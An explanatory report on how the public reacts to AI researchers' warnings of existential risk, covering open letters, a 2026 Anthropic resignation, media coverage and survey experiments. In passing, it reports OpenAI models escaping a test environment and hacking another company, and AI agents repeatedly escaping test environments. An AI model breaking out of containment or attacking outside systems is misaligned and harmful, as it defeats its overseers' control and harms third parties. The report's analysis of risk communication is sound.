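# Public reaction to AI researchers' warnings of existential risk

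## The warnings and the ways a public can react to them

Since 2023, many of the people who build artificial intelligence have told the public that it could kill everyone. Some did so in open letters while keeping their jobs, and others did so when they resigned. An existential-risk warning is a public statement that AI could kill all or most people, or permanently end human control of the future. People who issue these warnings usually want a pause, a treaty, a law, or at least protection for employees who speak up. In a democracy, all of these are easier to get if voters want them too. Most of the evidence on whether the warnings make voters want them comes from American surveys, experiments and elections.

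### What the researchers fear

The core fear combines misalignment and recursive self-improvement, which *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains for a general readership. Misalignment means that a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, possibly without anyone noticing until the system has more autonomy or ability. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems take over designing and training their successors, so that each generation may build the next one faster than people could. With both, people might hand control to systems whose aims nobody had properly checked, and discover the mistake too late to reverse it.

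Other researchers reject this forecast. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, noted that some think superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, will never come. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept the danger and campaign on it, but in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they cite survey research in which both experts and the public rate catastrophe as unlikely. So a person who hears a warning and is unconcerned is not necessarily ignorant, and may agree with the researchers who dispute it.

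### The warnings, March 2023 to September 2026

The series begins with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March 2023. The institute is a non-profit whose co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023). The signers called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist at the University of Montreal, signed it, and the institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures. The letter's starkest question, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", came after others about propaganda and machines taking fulfilling jobs, so someone could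 sign it or agree with it without thinking about extinction.

On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, confirmed that he had left Google after working there part-time for a decade. CNN reported that he left to speak freely about the dangers of AI, not to criticise the company. The remark most often quoted in connection with his departure is how he consoled himself for having built the technology: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Fortune (2023) reported that in the same interview he worried about "bad actors" using AI for bad things, which is a fear of misuse by people rather than of machines escaping human control.

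Four weeks later, extinction became the central concern. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in the United States, published a one-sentence statement (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The *Statement on AI Risk* declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no policy. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the chief executives of the three best-known laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The executives' signatures made it harder to dismiss the statement as the work of outsiders, but they also raised the suspicion that it was a marketing ploy, a possibility the Los Angeles Times (2023) raised in a headline question. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, argued in its *AI Extinction Statement Press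 Release* that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place". "Guardrails" is the everyday political word for binding safety rules on AI developers.

In 2024 the warnings came from people leaving OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo quit in April. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in May. Together they had led the team looking for ways to control AI more capable than all humans combined. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike's post on X, which said that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". By late August at least seven more people had left, including the co-founder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024).

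Some of those who had left then explained why the public had heard so little from inside the companies. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), published on 4 June, listed among the risks a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI staff, and six of the thirteen withheld their names. They argued that companies know far more about the dangers of their systems than they must disclose, that confidentiality agreements prevent employees who know about these dangers from speaking out, and that ordinary whistleblower law does not help because it covers illegal acts, which most of the risks in question do not yet involve. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism on matters of risk, to set up an anonymous channel to boards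 and regulators, to tolerate open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

The demand became much larger on 22 October 2025, when the institute behind the pause letter released a new text, as O'Brien (2025) reported that morning in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". Lifting the ban would therefore depend partly on public opinion. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists supporters who agree on little else, from the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's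 national security adviser. Signers also differed somewhat on what the statement meant. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as a call for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the institute that it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

Serving employees published another warning, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026. Its 1,171 early signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Schulman and Leike, who by now worked at Thinking Machines and Anthropic respectively. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signers five days later. The signers warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asked the US government to support an international effort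 to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also noted. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Yet Gold (2026) opened a CNN report, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, by saying that the staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development, and many people will have encountered the letter only in that stronger form.

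In September 2026, eight weeks before the US midterm elections, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends.

Bengio backed all four of the open statements from 2023 to 2025 and Hinton backed three, but the requests vary a great deal: a six-month pause, a "global priority" with no specific measures, protection for employees, a prohibition, and a set of tools that governments might use later. A pollster who wants to know whether the public supports "what the researchers are asking for" has to choose which request to ask about, and the answers may differ.

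### From hearing a warning to changing a law

"Public reaction" covers at least six things, and a warning can achieve one of them and fail at the next.

Awareness means only having heard of the warning or of the risk it describes. A nurse who sees a clip about Coxon on the evening news is aware of the warning, even if she takes it for a roundabout way of advertising how powerful the product is and is no more worried than before.

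Risk belief is how likely or how serious a person thinks the danger is. The two judgements can differ, since human extinction is about as serious as anything can be, even at odds of one in ten thousand. Two surveys may therefore seem to conflict only because one measured perceived odds and the other measured worry. Risk belief also doesn't determine what a person wants done. A retired engineer might put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and still oppose any slowdown, because he expects China to carry on regardless and would rather the United States developed advanced AI first. Nolan describes this fear of losing ground to China as long-held.

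Policy support means saying, when asked, that one favours a rule, a slowdown or a pause. It is easy to agree with an interviewer, who also chose the subject, so policy support does not show how much the issue matters to the person. For example, a shopkeeper might tell a pollster that the government should certainly test powerful AI systems before release, then choose a candidate for Congress based on rent and health insurance without recalling the conversation. He supports the policy, but the issue has little salience for him. Salience is the weight a person gives an issue relative to other issues, especially when voting.

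Trippenbach and colleagues emphasise this gap. They read the research as showing that most people favour strong regulation of AI but rank AI low when they have to compare it with war, climate change or unemployment. Their June 2025 fieldwork in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland produced the same ordering. The organisations behind the paper want to mobilise the public, and the paper recommends talking about jobs and children instead of extinction, so Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the claim that extinction warnings get little response. The distinction between support and salience holds whether or not that claim is right.

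Even strong salience may not affect how people vote. A parent for whom AI has become the most important issue in the country may find that both candidates in her district favour the same rules, or that neither has mentioned the subject. A warning can change her vote only if the candidates differ on AI. A changed vote does not guarantee a law, meaning a binding rule that a legislature or another authority has adopted. A man may switch parties to elect a state senator who promises guardrails, and she may win, but her bill may still die in committee.

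People can take these steps out of order. A translator who expects to lose her livelihood to AI may support a pause, and vote for one, while thinking the warnings of extinction absurd. Lawmakers can also act with little public pressure, or refuse to act despite wide support. Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing on political science, write that elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome on issues that get little public attention. So whether a law follows a warning does not show whether the public reacted to it.

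### What a lasting shift and a mandate would require

The question is whether, some time after a warning of existential risk, the public's beliefs about the risk, its support for policies, the importance it gives to AI, or its votes differ from what they would have been without the warning. Answering yes requires evidence that at least one of these changed, that the warning caused the change, and that the change persisted. Persistence is how much of the change remains weeks or months later.

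To show that opinion has changed, pollsters have to ask the same question before and after a warning. Most use repeated cross-sections, in which they ask a new sample each time. This method measures change in the population as a whole, but not in individuals. If a tenth of the public became convinced of the danger while another tenth stopped believing in it, the total would stay the same. Only a panel, which surveys the same people each time, can detect these individual changes.

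Establishing what caused a change in opinion is harder, because warnings seldom arrive alone. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. If worry about AI rose that August, polls taken before and after could not show how much of the rise was due to the letter and how much to the break-in. Comparing people who had heard of the letter with people who had not does not help much either, because those who follow AI news already differed from the rest. A randomised experiment solves this problem. Researchers show a warning to randomly chosen participants and something else to the others, so any difference between the groups larger than chance would produce comes from the warning. But the setting is artificial, because participants read to the end a text they might have scrolled past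 at home, and they see no opposing view.

An experiment that measures opinion minutes after participants read a warning can't show whether the effect lasts. To find out, researchers must question the same participants again weeks or months later. Concern that stays high in national polls for a year could reflect one lasting effect or a series of short ones from successive warnings, because warnings have been frequent since 2023.

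A mandate is the claim that an election result authorises a particular policy, and public support for the policy is not enough to justify that claim. Suppose 70 of a district's 100 voters tell a pollster that they favour compulsory safety tests for AI, but only four of them care enough to choose a candidate on that basis. Candidate A promises the tests, candidate B opposes them, and A wins by 55 votes to 45, with the support of all four. She would have won 51 to 49 even if those four had voted for B. She can truthfully say that most voters agree with her about the tests, but they did not elect her for that reason. A small group that cares intensely can still give politicians a motive to act without giving anyone a mandate. If A had won by 52 to 48, the same four voters would have decided the race, and every politician in the state would have had reason to court them, although 48 of her 52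 votes would still have come for other reasons.

Vote totals in such a district can't show whether people voted on AI or on rent. Evidence for a mandate has to come from surveys that make voters weigh AI against other issues, from voters' stated reasons, and from races where candidates campaigned on opposing positions on AI. Crediting a later law to the public also requires tracing its history to find out whether its sponsors were responding to voters or would have written the same bill anyway.

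## How a researcher's resignation reaches the public

Jacob Coxon's resignation drew far more attention on X than any earlier resignation by an AI researcher, and reporters followed it almost hour by hour. The case shows how a researcher's statement becomes national news, and what journalists leave out or change in the process.

### From a thread to the evening news

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. On the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, he published seven posts on X. In the first he announced his resignation and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". In the third he wrote the line about AI killing everyone and added that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026),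 highlights his next claim, that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but race anyway because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. Coxon thought the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Coxon had prepared the thread's launch. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts devoted to AI policy shared it with comments within 15 minutes. Such preparation is normal for someone with a message, but it makes the thread's early spread a poor measure of spontaneous alarm.

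Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI systems to their developers' intentions, replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% unless governments regulate more strongly or the laboratories slow down together, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

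Some news outlets misreported Hubinger's estimate. Scripps News, carrying the CNN report, wrote that he thought the chance was under 10%, perhaps because someone misread the "greater than" sign. This was the most serious error, because "under 10%" could mean one in a thousand, and a reader of the CNN story could have thought Hubinger was close to dismissing the danger. The Free Press Journal attached the condition about regulation or a joint slowdown to his estimate too, but the post quoted by other outlets contains no such condition. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) said in its opening line that three researchers had warned of destruction "this decade", which fits Coxon's deadline of about 2030 but not Hubinger's, which runs to 2036.

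Even the correct figure can mislead. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that researchers may use a 10% estimate as shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while most people would refuse to board a plane with those odds of crashing. Hubinger and Coxon also both said that present systems could not cause extinction. Hubinger said so in a follow-up post, to which Anthropic directed CNN when it asked for comment. Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that "right now there's no risk of extinction", but he sounded less reassuring in other interviews, which International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* collects. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and WIRED that colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time". People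 could therefore come away with quite different ideas of how soon he expected trouble, depending on which interview they saw.

Television took up the story the next day. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) ran for seven minutes on 9 September. The presenter interviewed a Wall Street Journal reporter rather than Coxon. Coxon also spoke to CBS News, TIME and Axios. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted that he had a Wikipedia article by that Wednesday, although he had revealed no secrets and others had been making the same argument for years.

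On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and a day later he told CNN, as quoted by paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He and Coxon agreed about the danger but much less about the remedy. Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". After four days of coverage about a junior researcher who quit, the essay shifted the story to the head of a leading laboratory saying that the industry should control its speed. People who first followed the news that weekend may have heard much more about pacing than about Coxon.

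### What 169 million views measure

Journalists used the view count on X to convey the size of the event. Harding, in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, reported 86 million views as of the morning of 9 September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported more than 115 million later that day, Forlini (2026) more than 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September, and paddo 169 million on 13 September.

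X counts a view each time the post appears on a logged-in user's screen, so one person who sees it five times can add five views, whether or not they read it. The view count equals more than six in ten of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States, a far larger share than uses X, so the views cannot each have come from a different American adult.

Reporters easily confuse the number of views with the number of people. Lichtenberg correctly gives the figure as views but later writes of "over 100 million accounts". The same confusion occurred in February 2026 in coverage of an essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer on AI and office work. *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026) gives 55 million views in the text but 50 million people in the photo caption.

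Another problem with Coxon's total of 169 million is that it covers only the first post, which mentions superintelligence and gambling with lives but not extinction. The sentence about killing us all came two posts later, and many people who saw the first post probably didn't open the rest. They may have seen that sentence in a headline or a television clip instead, but the total doesn't measure how many did.

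The number of likes is closer to a count of people than the number of views is, since an account can like a post only once. paddo recorded 790,000 likes, about one for every 210 views, and 164,000 reposts. That is still a very large response, though a like may express agreement, sympathy or amusement.

The view counts are more useful for comparing posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about one million in 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg. X counted views of all three posts in roughly the same way, so a gap this large probably reflects a real difference in exposure.

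The view counts also show roughly how fast attention faded. The post collected 86 million views in its first night. Between the afternoon of 10 September and 13 September it collected at most another 19 million, or about seven million a day, so its daily traffic had fallen by more than nine-tenths within the week. But these figures cover only one post, and the public may have moved on to interviews, articles or Amodei's essay without losing interest in the subject. A daily count of news stories or searches about AI risk, running from before the resignation until well after it, would be the right way to measure the peak and the fall. The extinction statement of May 2023 would need the same kind of count, because it was a document on a website and left no comparable record of views.

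### Why this resignation spread when others did not

Seniority does not explain the difference, because Leike was far more senior than Coxon. paddo credits the replies, because once Hubinger and others had confirmed the account, it no longer depended on one man's word. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also found the insiders' replies more shocking than the resignation. This explanation is plausible, but insiders had also agreed in *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier, and that letter did not cause a sensation on this scale. Its careful wording may have mattered as much as who signed it.

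Coxon told WIRED that his warning drew attention because of its timing. It came just after a summer in which AI agents had kept escaping from their test environments. Lichtenberg adds a cause unrelated to extinction: by September a large part of the public was already angry with the industry, often over electricity bills, and was receptive to the worst claims about it. Polls had found Americans evenly divided about data centres until February and March 2026, when a majority opposed them.

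Luck may have played a part too. Lichtenberg draws on the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they meet it, so they repeat it, and others then meet it more often. A cascade can start because a few prominent accounts happen to share a post at the right moment. False claims can spread this way as easily as true ones. So the reach of Coxon's thread is no reason to think he is more likely to be right than Sharma, and an equally good warning next year might get little attention. One case isn't enough to tell which of these explanations are correct, and they may all be.

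### What coverage does, and how long it lasts

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw set out agenda-setting, the classic account of how news affects its audience, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most. They also measured how much space and time the newspapers, magazines and broadcasts serving those voters gave to each issue. The two rankings matched closely, with a correlation above 0.9. McCombs and Shaw concluded that the news media strongly influence which issues people consider important, whether or not they influence people's opinions about them.

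A correlation in one college town does not show whether coverage shapes readers' concerns or follows them, since editors also print what they think readers care about. If the account is right, though, heavy coverage of the Coxon case should make AI more salient while it lasts, even among people whose estimate of the danger does not change. But it may not make the risk of extinction more salient. Axios noted that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres, so a voter who hears about Coxon for a week may simply think more about AI's effect on her electricity bill.

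The economist Anthony Downs described what happens when coverage moves on. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that American attention to most domestic problems goes through a five-stage cycle, using the environment as his main example.

| Stage in Downs's cycle | What happens | The nearest match in the AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | Experts are alarmed, and the public pays little attention | Researchers discuss extinction among themselves before 2023 |
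| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | A dramatic event wakes the public, which expects a quick solution | The week of Coxon's thread |
| Realising the cost | People learn that a solution needs money or sacrifice | Arguments over a pause, lost growth and China |
| Gradual decline of interest | People grow discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over | The drop in the thread's daily views, at most |
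| Post-problem | Attention stays low, with occasional revivals, but new institutions survive | Not yet |

The alarm fits Downs's account well. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Downs also thought a newly alarmed public would be enthusiastic and confident of solving the problem, but that enthusiasm is harder to find. Coxon himself said he did not believe the industry was on track to stop the race, and Forlini complained that posts like his leave people anxious and unsure what to do. This is a little unfair to Coxon, who had suggested coordination between companies and a possible ban, but a reader can't do much about either. Downs expected the drawbacks of acting to come up at a later stage, whereas opponents of regulation had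 already been citing competition with China for years.

Downs also said that the problems that tend to go through the cycle don't directly hurt most people, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and stop being exciting once they are no longer new. Extinction meets the first condition because it has not happened to anybody, and the AI industry is the powerful minority. On this reasoning, attention to extinction should fade faster than attention to data centres, whose neighbours hear the noise every day. The scheme's weakness is that Downs gave the stages no fixed lengths. Another escaped agent could bring the alarm back at any time, as events in 2023, 2024 and 2026 already have. A believer in the cycle could call the result either a revival or a new beginning, so a few weeks of news can only illustrate the theory, not test it.

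### Whether a departing insider is believable

Coxon gave up Anthropic shares to speak. He told Axios that he left after four months at the company, two months before his shares would have begun to vest, or become his own. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. TechSpot, however, reports that he moved to Anthropic only in July 2026, which would mean that he stayed about two months and left even longer before the shares began to vest.

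His sacrifice is evidence that he is sincere, because people seldom make sacrifices for a claim they think is false. But he still has personal interests in the matter. He holds equity in OpenAI, which could gain value if frightening talk makes AI companies look more valuable, as sceptics suppose, but could just as well lose value if the talk leads to strict rules. He also became famous overnight, and told WIRED that he might write independent commentary on AI.

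Coxon's sincerity does not make him right. He could report what his colleagues believe, and several of them promptly confirmed it, but he was less well placed to judge whether they are correct. His job had been to make models more capable, and according to The Free Press Journal, he had moved to safety research only a week before resigning. He also did not claim to have caught anyone in wrongdoing, and told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His thread is good evidence of the mood inside two companies. Using that mood to estimate the odds of extinction means relying on the judgement of the researchers he worked with, which other researchers dispute.

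The suspicion that talk of doom is advertising fell more heavily on Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic. The reasoning is that a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people took his post for either a terrible gaffe or deliberate fear marketing. But telling future shareholders that the company has no plan for controlling what it intends to build seems unlikely to raise the share price. Similar estimates also predate the listing. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and in 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". A company can still benefit from a warning its staff honestly believe.

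The Coxon case can't show how much resigning adds to a speaker's credibility with the public, because people heard him and Hubinger in the same news reports, often in the same minute. A randomised experiment could measure the effect by attributing the same warning to a departing researcher, a serving executive or an outside academic. There is some reason to expect the departing researcher to be believed most, since a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September found that many Americans lacked confidence in AI companies' ability to regulate themselves. But distrust of the companies could also extend to anyone who has worked for them.

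### How many people had heard of the risk

Very few American adults would have first heard of AI from Coxon. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, from February and March 2026, only 4% of 1,330 respondents had heard, read or seen nothing about AI, and 45% had heard a lot or a great deal. Those figures concern AI in general, so a person who has heard a great deal about chatbots may never have heard that anyone fears AI could cause human extinction.

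After the resignation, 69% of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The question did not mention Coxon or extinction, and some respondents may have said they had followed the news when they had not.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise public awareness of existential risks, asks Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts respondents as aware if they name AI, robots or computers without prompting. Otto, writing for the group, reports that awareness was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the most recent round. He calls the method rough, says some participants do not take the questions seriously, and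 does not consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. He is more confident that awareness is rising.

The rise from 7% to 24% is too large to be an accident of sampling, since each survey had about 300 participants and a margin of error of three to five percentage points. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, so they may follow technology more closely than the average American. The question is also a strict test of awareness, because someone who knows about the warnings counts as unaware if they consider nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid more likely.

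The rounds are too far apart for the series to show much about the effect of any particular warning. Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement both came between the April 2023 and April 2024 rounds, and the share who named AI rose from 12% to 15%, a difference small enough to be chance.

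## What a warning does to the people who read or hear it

An experimenter can show a warning to some people and not to others, which nobody could do in the week of Coxon's resignation. In most experiments on AI so far, people who had just read or heard a warning rated the danger higher than they had before, or higher than people who had seen nothing. The effect was usually modest, and support for rules did not always rise as much. Nobody knows how long the effect lasted, because none of the researchers contacted their participants again.

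### How much a warning raises the perceived danger

In the largest test, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). One group read five headlines and their opening lines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

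Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. The existential headlines raised the rating for existential harms by 0.28 points in February and by 0.25 in June. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one step and the rest not moving. In June Hoes and Gilardi also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the effect was 0.31 points. That is smaller relative to the length of the scale, and it was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. They made the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and among that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

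The wording of the question weakens the result a little, because it mixes what AI could do with what it will do. A reader could decide that AI is capable of destroying humanity and still think it never will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the February experiment, and later asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. But the effect they found twice was on the original question.

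The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* instead reports people's estimates of the probability of extinction. The change looks larger, but the study design was weaker. Alexia Georgiadis, a researcher at the group, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Everyone in a survey saw the same item, such as a CNN clip on Stephen Hawking's fears or an article from the Dutch newspaper Trouw. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, both before and after seeing the item. Across all 500 people, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants also added AI to their list of the most likely causes of extinction, or moved it higher. Videos had more effect than articles, and women's answers changed more than men's.

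Georgiadis had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the clip and how much from answering the same question twice in one sitting. The list of causes is an especially doubtful measure because someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will think of AI when asked again, whether or not the video convinced them.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. The average estimate rose after each one, by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The largest rise followed an essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who wanted AI development shut down. One of the smallest followed a Fox News article on Geoffrey Hinton, who had said it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. With only 50 people per item, another sample could easily have produced a different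 ranking.

The most dramatic shift came at a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026, where the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience before and after the lecture. The poll asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarised the book's argument in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

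The median makes the change in the room look larger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint. The median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which counts as 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 went up and 6 went down.

Those who knew least about the subject were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised it and one lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised it, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts might give more weight to the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models learn human values from human writing, but they accept that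 two people are very little evidence.

If people new to the topic are generally the most easily influenced, the early experiments may overstate the effect the same clip would have now. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that unprompted awareness in the group's American samples rose from 7% in December 2022, when Georgiadis ran her surveys, to 34% in a new round after the summer of 2026.

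### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics say that extinction warnings distract people from the damage AI already does, and that this benefits the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether the warnings distract readers. If they do, people who have just read about the end of humanity should care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

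Contrary to the critics' prediction, the existential headlines in February also raised the rating for immediate harms, by 0.18 points on the five-point scale. In June the rise was 0.12 points, which was no longer distinguishable from chance after correction. Only the May experiment, with 3,000 people, gave the critics some support. Readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold below which researchers usually treat a result as more than chance. The same readers rated immediate harms as slightly more likely, though that could also be chance. Neither effect appeared in June, when Hoes and Gilardi asked a larger sample the same questions.

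In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, much as Trippenbach and colleagues would expect. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

This answers the critics only with regard to individual readers. A survey respondent can give every danger on the list a high rating. But space on front pages and time in committee hearings are limited, and an editor who leads with Coxon has to move another story down. An experiment on readers cannot test whether such coverage displaces other stories, or whether the displaced stories are usually about biased software.

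The headlines behind the February result covered only existential harms, yet their effect on views of immediate harms was almost two-thirds as large as their effect on views of existential ones. Some readers may simply have become gloomier about AI in general, without accepting any particular argument about losing control of it.

### Why more fear does not always mean more support for rules

Johanna Roniger compared frightening and hopeful warnings in her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups, one of which read no article. The other three each read an article explaining that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they escaped control. The fearful article covered only these risks. The hopeful one focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one started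 with the fearful message and ended with the hopeful one.

The fearful article raised belief in existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Among readers of the fearful article, 9% rated the risk extremely high, the top of a 7-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's.

The order was different when Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level, and the hopeful article raised it most. But the differences between the three were small enough to be chance, so the sound conclusion is that hope raised support at least about as much as fear did, even though it frightened people less.

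Roniger explains this with a mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how a message has its effect. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation. Readers of the hopeful article felt less afraid, but they had more confidence that regulation would work and found the article more credible, which made up for the weaker fear. Confidence that regulation would work seemed to matter even more for support than fear did.

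People who learn of a danger have a reason to want it dealt with, but they have a reason to support a particular law only if they think it would reduce the danger. If they expect companies to ignore the law, or the agency enforcing it to hire people who don't understand the technology, a more frightening article may worry them more without increasing their support for the agency. A warning that doesn't include solutions doesn't help them judge whether a law would work.

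The statistical evidence is weaker than the reasoning, though. Roniger assigned the articles at random but could not do the same with the belief that regulation works, which she measured in the same survey. People who already liked regulation would probably say that it works. To settle the matter, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same account of the danger, then give a random half of them evidence that a regulator could control it.

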